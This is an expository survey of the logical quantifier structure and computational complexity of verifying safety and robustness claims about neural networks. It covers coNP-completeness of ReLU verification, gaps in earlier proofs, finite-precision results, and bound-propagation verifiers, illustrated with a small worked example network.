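# Quantifier structure of safety and robustness properties of AI systems

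## Safety claims as formulas with quantifiers

A safety property of an AI system is a statement that the system behaves acceptably over some range of situations. A robustness property is a safety property in which the situations are disturbances, such as altered inputs, sensor noise or faults in the memory that holds the system's parameters. Some of these statements are far harder to settle than others, partly because of their logical form. The symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists") are called quantifiers. "No slight change to this photograph alters its label" starts with a single ∀, since it means that for every slight change, the label stays the same. "Some sticker makes the classifier output *speed limit* for every road sign" starts with ∃ followed by ∀. The sequence of quantifiers at the front of a claim is its *quantifier prefix*. The prefix limits how hard the claim can be to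 decide and determines what someone would have to produce to challenge or defend it.

Besides its quantifiers, a complete claim needs the sets they range over and a condition that can be checked at a single point of those sets. Marro and Lombardi (2023) state three such claims about a classifier f in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. An attack on the input x can succeed if there exists an input x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Robust training can succeed if there exist parameters θ such that, for every x′ within distance ε of x, the classifier with those parameters gives x′ and x the same label. In all three, the condition compares two labels, which can be checked for a particular x′ (and a particular θ) by running the classifier twice, so the difficulty comes from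 the quantifiers.

The strength of a claim depends on the sets its quantifiers range over as well as on the prefix. A larger ε makes the robustness claim stronger and the attack claim weaker. If the set is empty, every universal claim about it is true for any system. Restricting the range also requires a different connective under each quantifier. "Every x in A satisfies Φ" means ∀x (x in A → Φ), while "some x in A satisfies Φ" means ∃x (x in A ∧ Φ). Marro and Lombardi's main theorem, as printed, uses → under ∃. It says there is a θ such that, if θ is a valid parameter setting, the classifier is robust. Read literally, this is true if even one setting is invalid. They surely mean that there is a valid θ for which the classifier is robust.

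### The order of the quantifiers

"One key opens every door" has the form ∃k ∀d (key k opens door d), and "every door has a key" has the form ∀d ∃k (key k opens door d). In a building with a master key, both claims hold. If each door needs a different key, only the second claim holds. The ∃∀ claim always implies the ∀∃ claim, because the master key works for each door. The converse fails because the choice of key in the ∀∃ claim may depend on the door. In general, each choice in a quantifier prefix may depend only on the choices to its left.

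The order of quantifiers sometimes makes no difference. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, considers the claim that the largest independent set (a set of vertices with no edges between them) in a graph has exactly k members. The claim holds if there is an independent set S with k members and every set S′ with more than k members is not independent. The condition on S′ doesn't depend on S, so the two quantifiers can be swapped. Katz contrasts this with the claim that no formula with fewer clauses computes the same function as a given formula. This claim holds if, for every smaller formula, there is an input on which the two formulas differ. That input depends on the smaller formula, and no one knows how to swap these quantifiers.

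### An example network

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values before it, adds a constant and applies an activation function, very often ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The following network has two inputs, both between 0 and 0.5:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|.

At most one of the two ReLU nodes is above zero at a time, and the output is the distance between the inputs. The network is small enough to settle by hand every question that becomes hard for large networks. Here is one claim of each form about it, with all variables ranging over [0, 0.5]:

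- ∀x1 ∀x2: N(x1, x2) ≤ 0.5. True, since two points of the interval are never further apart than its length.
- ∃x1 ∃x2: N(x1, x2) ≥ 0.4. True, for instance at (0.5, 0), where the output is 0.5.
- ∃x1 ∀x2: N(x1, x2) ≤ 0.25. True, with x1 = 0.25, the midpoint.
- ∀x2 ∃x1: N(x1, x2) ≤ 0.1. True, since the answer x1 = x2 gives 0.

Two neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one block, because choosing two numbers is the same as choosing one pair. So the claims in the first two lines each have one block, and the other two each have one alternation.

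Now keep the condition N ≤ 0.1 from the last line and put ∃x1 ∀x2 in front of it. The claim becomes false: whatever x1 is, one end of the interval lies at least 0.25 away from it. Optimisation gives the exact size of the gap. If x1 comes first, the worst x2 is an end of the interval, so the largest output is the greater of x1 and 0.5 − x1. That is smallest at x1 = 0.25, and therefore

min over x1 of max over x2 of N = 0.25.

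If x2 comes first, x1 can copy it, and

max over x2 of min over x1 of N = 0.

So for any threshold from 0 up to but not including 0.25, the ∀∃ claim holds and the ∃∀ claim fails. For every function, max-min is no greater than min-max, because for any values a and b, the minimum over x1 of N(x1, b) is at most N(a, b), which is at most the maximum over x2 of N(a, x2). The inequality therefore still holds when b is chosen to make the left side as large as possible and a to make the right side as small as possible.

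Suppose x1 is the setting of a controller, x2 is a disturbance and N is the resulting error. An engineer who retunes the controller after seeing each disturbance measures an error of 0. If the engineer has to fix the setting before the system goes into service, the lowest error they can guarantee is 0.25. A report that gives only the lower number covers the case where the setting can change with each disturbance, but the customer may have asked about a single setting for all disturbances.

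### Certificates and complexity classes

Complexity theory deals with decision problems, which are infinite families of yes-or-no questions. Here the problem is to decide, given any network, sets of inputs and bound, whether the claim holds. A single claim about N has no complexity in this sense, because once its answer is known there is nothing left to compute. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of the question's length bounds its running time, and P is the class of decision problems that such algorithms solve. A *certificate* is evidence that a checker can verify in time polynomial in the length of the question and the certificate.

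Katz defines NP and coNP using a checking machine M that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question q. A problem is in NP if the answer to q is yes exactly when ∃w M(q, w) = 1, so any w that M accepts certifies a yes answer. It is in coNP if the answer is yes exactly when ∀w M(q, w) = 1, so any w that M rejects certifies a no answer. The pair (0.5, 0) is a certificate for the claim that N reaches 0.4 and a counterexample to the claim that N never exceeds 0.4. Checking it takes one run of the network (two subtractions, two ReLUs and one addition) and a comparison of the output with 0.4.

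Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a draft of their textbook, define the next level by adding one alternation. A problem is in Σ2P if the answer to q is yes exactly when

∃u ∀v M(q, u, v) = 1,

where u and v are strings of length polynomial in the length of q. For Π2P the prefix is ∀u ∃v. They also give an equivalent description through an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question of some fixed kind in a single step. A Σ2P problem is one that a machine can solve by guessing u and then consulting an oracle for satisfiability, the standard NP problem of whether some choice of truth values makes a logical formula true. Once u is fixed, "for every v" is the negation of an NP statement, and the oracle can settle it.

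The negation of an ∃∀ claim is a ∀∃ claim, so Π2P consists of the problems whose no-answers form a Σ2P problem. Both classes contain NP and coNP. More alternating quantifier blocks give higher levels, and the levels together make up the *polynomial hierarchy*. Unlimited alternation gives PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

What a short certificate can do depends on the prefix:

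| Prefix | Class | Evidence that a true claim is true | Evidence that a false claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃ | NP | the object itself | no short form in general |
| ∀ | coNP | no short form in general | one counterexample |
| ∃∀ | Σ2P | the object, plus a proof that it works against everything | a reply to every possible object |
| ∀∃ | Π2P | a reply to every possible challenge | one challenge, plus a proof that nothing answers it |

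The example network illustrates the third row. A person who offers x1 = 0.25 in support of ∃x1 ∀x2: N ≤ 0.25 has supplied the required x1, but a sceptic still has to check that N ≤ 0.25 for every x2. Refuting ∃x1 ∀x2: N ≤ 0.1 requires a rule that gives an x2 for every x1, such as x2 = 0 when x1 ≥ 0.25 and x2 = 0.5 when x1 < 0.25. A single pair of numbers is not enough. This rule is short because N has two inputs. For a network with thousands of inputs, a list of replies may have exponentially many entries.

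A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate each question of that problem into a question of this one with the same answer. Complete problems are the hardest in their class. The standard complete problem for Σ2P is deciding whether ∃u ∀v φ(u, v) is true, where φ is a logical formula over true-or-false variables.

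No one has proved that any of these classes differ. Most complexity theorists believe that each level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below it, a conjecture that generalises P ≠ NP. If Σ2P = Π2P, the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level, and if P = NP, it collapses to P. The claim that ∃∀ problems are harder than ∀ problems depends on this conjecture. It also concerns only the worst case, so a particular network may be easy. Marro and Lombardi note that Boolean formulas with an ∃∀ prefix are in practice much harder to solve than formulas with ∃ alone.

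### Networks as formulas of real addition

The definitions above quantify over finite strings, but the inputs of N are real numbers, most of which have no finite description. So it is not obvious that a claim about a network on real inputs belongs anywhere in the hierarchy.

Logicians solved this problem before it came up for neural networks. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, studied sentences built from real variables, rational coefficients, addition, =, <, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers, with no products of variables. They showed that such a sentence keeps its truth value if each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of rational numbers. A computer can therefore decide it by trying cases, though some of those rationals may be exponentially long, and the procedure needs exponential memory. Sontag (1985), in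 *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy*, found the exact complexity when the number of quantifier blocks is fixed. With k alternating blocks, deciding these sentences is complete for the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy, for example Σ2P for ∃∀ and Π2P for ∀∃.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a preprint of 25 September, applies this theorem to networks. The idea is that a piecewise linear network is itself a formula of real addition, and a short one. Write h1 and h2 for the values of the two ReLU nodes of N and y for its output. The following formula, G, is true exactly when those are the values that N computes from x1 and x2:

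[(x1 − x2 ≥ 0 ∧ h1 = x1 − x2) ∨ (x1 − x2 < 0 ∧ h1 = 0)]
∧ [(x2 − x1 ≥ 0 ∧ h2 = x2 − x1) ∨ (x2 − x1 < 0 ∧ h2 = 0)]
∧ y = h1 + h2.

Each ReLU adds one bracket, so the formula grows in proportion to the network. A network with a million ReLUs needs a million brackets, even though its nodes could in principle be on and off in 2^1,000,000 combinations. The claim about the midpoint then becomes

∃x1 ∀x2 ∀h1 ∀h2 ∀y: 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5 ∧ [(0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5 ∧ G) → y ≤ 0.25].

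The new variables h1, h2 and y are in the ∀ block, so there are still two blocks. Because the inputs determine the node values uniquely, "the computed y satisfies the bound" is equivalent to both "every y that fits G satisfies it" and "some y that fits G satisfies it". One can therefore always pick the quantifier that adds no alternation.

Wurm derives a membership lemma from this. If the activations are piecewise linear with rational coefficients, and the quantified objects are inputs or things added to inputs, then a property with k quantifier blocks lies in Σ_kP or Π_kP, depending on its leading quantifier. For k = 1, the lemma repeats an argument that verification researchers had used many times. To show that N reaches 0.4, one guesses which nodes are on, say the first on and the second off. This leaves a set of linear inequalities, x1 − x2 ≥ 0.4 with both inputs between 0 and 0.5, which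 linear programming can solve in polynomial time. One solution is (0.5, 0).

Wurm fits the properties he studies into one schema:

Q1 p ∈ 𝒫, Q2 x ∈ A: Φ(N_p, x).

Q1 and Q2 are quantifiers, x is an input from the set A, p is a perturbation from the set 𝒫, N_p is the network under that perturbation, and Φ is a condition made of linear constraints on the network's values at one point. In ordinary robustness, the network stays fixed and only x varies, so 𝒫 is trivial. A problem's complexity depends on two features, which Wurm calls alternation and arithmetic. Alternation is the pattern of Q1 and Q2, which sets the level in the hierarchy. Arithmetic is how p enters the computation. If p is added to an input, the example network computes |x1 + p − x2|, which is as linear as before, and p is one more variable in its quantifier block. If p instead replaces the weight on x1 in the first node, that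 node computes ReLU(p·x1 − x2). When p and x1 are both unknown, this contains a product of two variables, so the formula is no longer one of real addition. Sontag's theorem therefore doesn't cover problems with quantified weights. They fall into ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution, which a later section covers.

### Upper bounds and hardness

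The membership lemma gives only an upper bound. It does not prove the stronger claim in Wurm's introduction, which places a property at the level its prefix dictates "and nowhere else". Sontag's completeness result concerns all sentences with a given prefix. The sentences that come from one kind of question about networks are a small part of these and may be easier. Showing that they are not requires translating an arbitrary instance of a complete problem into a network and a claim about it, and each problem needs its own translation.

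For ReLU networks, the universal claim "every input in this set gives an output in that set" is coNP-complete, as the next section explains. For networks whose nodes all compute the identity function, the same claim with the same prefix is in P, because the whole network is one linear map and a linear program decides the question. Wurm shows that the claim "every input has some small perturbation that changes its label", which has the prefix ∀∃, lies in Π2P, but leaves open whether it is complete for that class. The prefix also depends partly on how one writes the claim. Katz's claim about independent sets fits both ∃∀ and ∀∃, which suggests that neither describes it tightly.

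The preprint is new, and Wurm says he used a large language model to propose formalisations and draft arguments, and checked every proof himself. I would not rely on every result in it yet, but the membership lemma is safe to use. A reader can follow its half-page proof using the formula for N, and the proof otherwise relies on a theorem from 1985.

The lemma covers ReLU, leaky ReLU, identity and step functions, but not smooth activations such as the sigmoid, or the attention layers of language models, which multiply node values by one another. For these systems, the prefix still gives a bound if every quantified object is a bit string of limited length, as it is on any actual computer. One run of the system then takes polynomial time, and the claim has the form that Arora and Barak use to define the classes. Marro and Lombardi accordingly state their results on attacks and robust training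 for every polynomial-time classifier on fixed-precision inputs, and the problems are already hard in the special case of ReLU networks.

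## Claims about every input, and why checking them is coNP-complete

Most safety claims that people try to prove about neural networks begin with a single ∀ and involve a set of inputs and a set of outputs, both described by linear inequalities. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines the two basic problems. *Reachability* is the problem of deciding whether some input in a set A gives an output in a set B, and *interval verification* is the problem of deciding whether every input in A does. In a safety question, B usually holds the bad outputs for reachability and the acceptable ones for interval verification.

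A violation of an interval claim is a single input in A whose output lies outside B, so searching for one is an ∃ question. If several inequalities describe B, an output lies outside B if it breaks any of them, so the search splits into one reachability question per inequality. For example, checking that an output always lies between 0.1 and 0.3 means asking whether any input in A gives less than 0.1 and whether any gives more than 0.3. The claim holds exactly when both answers are no.

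Local robustness is also an interval claim if distance means the largest change in any one coordinate. A classifier with several outputs assigns the label whose output is largest, so local robustness at x̄ means that the same output stays largest for every x within ε of x̄. The inputs within ε form a box, and "output j is at least as large as output i" is a linear condition on the outputs.

The example network N(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2| becomes a classifier if it labels a pair "far apart" when N ≥ 0.25 and "close" otherwise. At (0.4, 0.1) the output is 0.3 and the label is "far apart". If each coordinate may move by up to ε, the output can fall by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.02 it stays at or above 0.26, and the classifier is robust at this point. With ε = 0.03 the claim is

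∀x1 ∀x2: (0.37 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.43 ∧ 0.07 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.13) → N(x1, x2) ≥ 0.25,

and the input (0.37, 0.13), with output 0.24, refutes it.

Wurm's 2024 paper also treats the claim that *some* label is the right one throughout the box, which has the form ∃j ∀x. Despite this second-level form, the claim stays in coNP for ReLU networks because j ranges over a short list of labels. A checker can run through the list or evaluate the network at x̄ to find the only candidate.

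### A short certificate for every violation

The natural certificate for a violation is the bad input itself, but it might take exponentially many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by guessing which ReLUs are on, as in the earlier proof that N reaches 0.4. For any ReLU network, the steps are:

1. For each ReLU, guess whether it is on (its weighted sum is at least 0) or off (the sum is at most 0). This takes one bit per ReLU.
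2. Replace each ReLU that is on by its weighted sum, replace each one that is off by 0, and add the inequality that says the guess was right. Every node value is now a linear function of the input.
3. Add the inequalities for A and the output inequality that describes the violation.
4. Solve the resulting linear program, which takes polynomial time.

If a bad input exists, the on-off pattern it produces makes the program solvable. Conversely, any solution of the program is a bad input, because the inequalities from step 2 ensure that the network produces the guessed on-off pattern on that input.

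In the example with ε = 0.03, suppose the guess is that the first ReLU is on and the second is off. The linear program then minimises the output x1 − x2 subject to the box constraints and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. The minimum is 0.24, at (0.37, 0.13), which violates the claim because it is below 0.25. For ε = 0.02 the minimum is 0.26, so this pattern contains no violation. The other three patterns all require x1 ≤ x2, which the box excludes, so checking all four proves the claim. A network with r ReLUs has up to 2^r patterns, and this method must check all of them to prove a claim but needs only one that contains a violation to refute it.

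A solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the program. Sälzer and Lange conclude that whenever the answer to a reachability question is yes, some short input proves it. A false safety claim of this kind therefore has a counterexample short enough to serve as a certificate, so these claims are in coNP.

Wurm's 2024 proof covers only distances whose balls have flat sides, and under Euclidean distance the inputs within ε form a ball with a curved boundary. Euclidean robustness over ReLU networks is still in coNP, because once the pattern is fixed, finding the nearest bad input to x̄ is a convex quadratic program, which is also solvable in polynomial time.

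### From 3SAT to a network

To prove hardness, it is enough to translate one NP-complete problem into the search for a violation. The usual choice is 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is three literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or".

Wurm's 2026 preprint gives a construction that is easy to check by hand. Each variable a becomes one input z, and four kinds of gadget build the rest:

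- literal a: 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)
- literal ¬a: 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)
- clause: ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of its three literal values
- output: M, the sum of all the clause values

The value of the literal a is 0 up to z = ½, rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The value of ¬a is 1 up to z = 0, falls to 0 at z = ½ and stays there. The two are never both positive. The clause gadget caps the sum s at 1.

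For example, the network for (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) has three inputs, twelve literal nodes, four clause nodes and one output node.

| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Output M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On inputs of 0 and 1, M counts the satisfied clauses. We must also show that no fractional input, which corresponds to no assignment, scores higher than every assignment. We can show this by rounding every coordinate above ½ up to 1 and every other coordinate down to 0. If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, then each of its literals already had the value 0 at the fractional input, so the clause contributed nothing there. Every other clause contributes at most 1. The fractional input therefore never scores more than the assignment it rounds to.

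For a formula with m clauses, M reaches m if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds m − 1 otherwise. For the formula above, M reaches 2. For the unsatisfiable formula (a ∨ a ∨ a) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬a), M never exceeds 1, since only one of the formula's literals can be positive at a time. So the claim "M ≤ m − ½ for every input" is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast procedure for checking interval claims would also decide 3SAT, and interval verification is coNP-complete.

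We can use the same network to show that local robustness is just as hard to check. We build a classifier with two outputs, M and the constant m − ½, and centre the box at (½, …, ½) with ε = ½, so that it covers every input with coordinates between 0 and 1. At the centre M is 0, so the classifier chooses the constant's label. Some input in the box gets the other label exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Multiplying each coordinate's offset from the centre by 50 in the first layer reduces the radius to 0.01 without altering the argument. For inputs of fixed precision, Marro and Lombardi prove that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete and proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

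Checking a claim about every input is hard even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that searching for a violation is NP-complete for networks that may be deep but have at most four nodes in each layer.

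Copies of the example network are also enough to make the problem hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, points out that the maximum of the sum of |xi − xj| over the edges of a graph, with all inputs between 0 and 1, equals the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the vertices are split in two. With the other inputs fixed, the sum is a convex function of each xi, so it has a maximum at xi = 0 or xi = 1. The whole sum therefore has a maximum where every input is 0 or 1, which splits the vertices into two groups. For a triangle, |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3| never exceeds 2, because two of the three vertices must share a group. For general graphs, finding the maximum is the MaxCut problem, which is NP-hard. Each term takes two ReLUs and is trivial to analyse alone, so the difficulty comes from the inputs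 that the terms share.

### The gaps in the first proofs

Credit for the theorem usually goes to a 2017 paper by Guy Katz (not the Katz of the lecture notes in the previous section) and colleagues, which introduced the verifier Reluplex. The theorem is correct, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the paper's proof. The argument for membership in NP relies on guessing a bad input but doesn't bound its length, a problem the on-off pattern avoids.

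The hardness half of the proof fails because one gadget is faulty. The 2017 construction needs inputs close to 0 or 1, and it uses ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to enforce this. The claim is that, for x between 0 and 1, this value lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But for ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5 the value is 0, so the gadget accepts the midpoint. The construction computes a negation as 1 − x and a clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3). If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, so the literals in each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied. Even the unsatisfiable formula (a ∨ a ∨ a) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬a) then appears to have a solution.

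Sälzer and Lange's replacement is ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. This is the example network with its second input fixed at ½ and ½ subtracted from its output. A later, extended version of the Reluplex paper also repaired the gadget but left the membership argument unchanged. The first complete proof appeared in Sälzer and Lange's conference paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), which the 2022 article expands.

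### Smooth activations

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function can move the problem out of coNP. If nodes can square their input, a network can multiply, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. A reachability question can then encode whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, and reachability becomes ∃ℝ-complete.

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the related tanh raise a different problem because they involve the exponential function. No one has proved that an exact algorithm exists for these activations. Membership in ∃ℝ would imply one, so that is unproven too, although these activations are commonly placed there. Bournez and colleagues write that decidability here rests on contested hypotheses. Wurm's 2024 paper connects exponential activations to Tarski's exponential problem, the open question of whether any algorithm can decide statements about real numbers that contain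 the exponential function. Even checking a proposed counterexample is difficult, because the outputs are generally irrational and computing more digits can never confirm that two outputs are exactly equal.

Allowing a small error brings the problem back to NP. In the version that Bournez and colleagues study, the verifier has a tolerance δ. Suppose an output is bad if it is at least 0.4, and δ = 0.01. The verifier must answer yes if some output reaches 0.39, and no if every output stays below 0.38. If the largest output falls in between, either answer is acceptable. An answer of no therefore still guarantees that no output reaches 0.4, but an answer of yes is occasionally a false alarm. Bournez and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other common activations, even when no layer has more than six nodes. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the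 Exponential Function Problem* (2023) credits an earlier result of the same kind to work on reachability analysis with an error tolerance.

### Finite precision

A deployed network rounds after every operation, often to 8 or 16 bits, so a proof about the ideal network, which calculates with exact real numbers, may not hold for the deployed one. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, classify the complexity of searching for a violation under several kinds of arithmetic. They also distinguish two languages for describing the allowed inputs and the bad outputs. Linear specifications are the linear inequalities used so far. Bit-vector specifications are logical conditions on the individual bits of the numbers, such as "the last bit of the output is 1".

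| Network and arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | not classified |
| Network already rounded to a finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact network, fixed-point width supplied separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact network, floating-point width supplied separately, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
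| Exact network, any floating-point width supplied separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP with exponential time. The hardness in the linear column comes from the 3SAT construction, whose constants are 0, 1 and ½ and therefore survive rounding. (The figure in the paper misprints the gadget that forces inputs to be 0 or 1, and Sälzer and Lange's version should take its place.)

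The table lists PSPACE only for bit-vector specifications where the width is given as a separate number. The number 1,000,000 has twenty binary digits, but an input of that width has a million. A counterexample can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem statement, and a condition on individual bits may rule out any shorter one. For fixed-point numbers, the procedure by Alsmann and colleagues needs little memory because it reads all the numbers in step, one bit at a time from the least significant end, and stores only the carries. Floating-point addition first shifts one number to line it up with the other, and the shift can span too many bits to store, so the last entry in the table remains open.

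In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying rounded networks is PSPACE-hard for bit-vector specifications when the width is supplied separately. They did not prove PSPACE-completeness, and their result does not apply to linear specifications. It is often misread as showing that rounding a network raises the difficulty of verifying it from NP to PSPACE. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, for instance, mentions the bit-vector specifications but presents the PSPACE result as a gap between realistic implementations and the ideal mathematical form. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in difficulty to the richer specification language. Their own table supports a narrower explanation, since the problem stays in NP with bit-vector specifications when the network is supplied already rounded.

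The linear entries in the last three rows deserve some caution. The proof that they lie in NP assumes that rounding the network to the stated width takes polynomial time. But rounding a weight of 1/3 to a width of a million bits gives a number a million bits long, so writing it down already takes exponential time in the length of the question. The proof also uses the bound on solutions of linear programs, but a network that rounds at every step is no longer linear on each on-off pattern. The case that matters most in practice, an already rounded network with linear specifications, doesn't depend on either step, because one can guess an input in the finite format and run the network.

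### Easier cases and approximate answers

Although the problem is hard in the worst case, restricted classes may have fast algorithms, and the number of on-off patterns that can occur helps identify those classes. Sälzer and Lange observe that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, there are only a fixed number of linear programs to solve. Fixing the number of inputs also helps. Soltanalian examines one-layer networks with 3 inputs and 32 ReLUs, which have up to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, conceivable patterns. However, the largest output must occur where three planes meet, each either a face of the input box or the boundary at which some ReLU switches, and there are only 8,436 triples of planes to try.

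*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives polynomial-time algorithms for simpler classifiers by allowing some slack in the radius. The algorithm either finds an adversarial example within distance γδ or certifies that there is none within δ. For linear classifiers, γ is 1 and the answer is exact, because the worst change moves each input coordinate by δ in the direction determined by its weight. For classifiers that threshold a polynomial of degree 2, γ grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of input coordinates. If the algorithm returns an example at a distance between δ and γδ, it remains undecided whether there is one within δ.

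Approximating the largest output of a general ReLU network is also hard. Soltanalian relies on a 2001 theorem of Håstad's, which implies that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable 3SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment satisfies at most 90% of the clauses. Since the output M of Wurm's network counts satisfied clauses, it is also NP-hard to tell networks whose largest output is m from networks whose largest output is at most 0.9m. An algorithm that always estimated the maximum to within 5% could tell these apart. Weng and colleagues had already published a similar hardness result in 2018 for approximating the size of the smallest change that alters a label.

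### Random noise in the weights

Hard instances might still be so sensitive to small changes that they never occur by accident. The standard precedent is the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on contrived problems. Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that a little random noise in the numbers makes its expected running time polynomial. Soltanalian asks whether the same holds for verification. An adversary chooses a network, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ perturbs every weight and bias once, and the results are rounded to a fine grid. The verifier must then decide an ordinary claim about every input of the resulting network, never certifying a false claim (soundness) and always reaching an answer (completeness).

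He proves that, unless NP ⊆ BPP, no such verifier runs in expected time polynomial in the size of the network, the length of its coefficients and 1/σ for every network the adversary might choose. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and few complexity theorists expect it to contain NP. The result already holds at σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer and coefficients between −1 and 1.

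The ordinary 3SAT reduction would not work with this noise, because an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that satisfies all but one clause. That leaves a gap of only 1 in the output, while the total effect of the noise grows with the number of coefficients. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's formulas, which are either satisfiable or fail on at least a tenth of their clauses under every assignment. His network uses four ReLUs per clause, and its largest output is one third of the number of clauses that the best assignment satisfies. For a formula with m clauses, he sets the threshold at 19m/60, so the largest output lies at least m/60, or about 0.0167m, above or below it. His upper bound on the shift caused by the noise has an expected value of about 0.009m. The margin and the expected bound both grow in proportion to m, and the bound's fluctuations are small by comparison,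 so the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Running the supposed verifier on the noisy network, with a time limit, would then solve an NP-hard problem with a small chance of error.

In Soltanalian's calculations, the amount of noise his bound could tolerate depended heavily on the size of the gap. He joined up to 128 small networks and measured how much noise the bound could tolerate in half of the random draws. The tolerable noise stayed near 0.0011 at every size when all the components had a gap, but when only one did, it fell from 0.0012 for a single component to 0.0000085 for 128.

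Soltanalian's paper is a technical report, and he acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. The central steps are short inequalities that readers can check, and the hardness result they build on is well established. The theorem covers only noise in the weights and keeps the input box and the threshold exact. It doesn't cover verifiers that may answer "unknown", and it implies nothing about typical trained networks. Soltanalian also leaves open the possibility of polynomial-time verification for networks with few inputs, with few ReLUs that can switch within the input box, or with wide margins produced by training.

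## What counts as evidence for a claim about every input

One bad input refutes a claim about every input, but a proof of the claim has to cover the whole set. For example, the network N(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2| never exceeds 0.75 when both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. Testing a million inputs wouldn't prove this, because the tests don't rule out a larger output at an untested input. Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers, and most combine a method for bounding the output with a method for dividing the problem into cases.

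### Bounds and case splits

*Bound propagation* sends ranges through the network in place of numbers. In N, the differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 0.5, and the sum lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound of 1.0 is correct, but it doesn't prove N ≤ 0.75. The output could reach 1.0 only if both ReLUs were at 0.5, which can't happen because one of them is always 0. Bound propagation misses this because it tracks each ReLU's range separately.

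Splitting the inputs into two cases recovers the missing fact. If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU is 0, and if x1 ≤ x2, the first ReLU is 0. The output is at most 0.5 in both cases, and the two cases cover every input, so the claim holds. Cutting the range of x1 in half also works, but barely. For x1 between 0 and 0.25, the two ReLUs reach at most 0.25 and 0.5, which add up to exactly 0.75, and the other half gives the same sum.

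*Branch and bound* automates this procedure. The verifier computes a bound for the whole set and stops if the bound proves the claim. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the set in two and repeats the process on each part. The result is a tree of cases with a successful bound at every leaf. For ReLU networks the method is complete, because a linear program is enough to decide the claim on any part where every ReLU is fixed as on or off.

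Many ReLUs need no split because they stay on or stay off for every allowed input. In the earlier robustness example around (0.4, 0.1), with ε = 0.02, x1 − x2 stays between 0.26 and 0.34, so the first ReLU is always on and the second always off. Verifiers can prove robustness to small input changes in large networks partly because most ReLUs are stable in this way.

Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. On that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its values at the two ends. In N, both ReLUs have l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, which gives

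ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.25,
ReLU(x2 − x1) ≤ 0.5(x2 − x1) + 0.25.

Adding the two lines cancels x1 and x2 and leaves N ≤ 0.5, the exact maximum, without any split. This method, *linear bound propagation*, works better than intervals here because it records how each node depends on the inputs.

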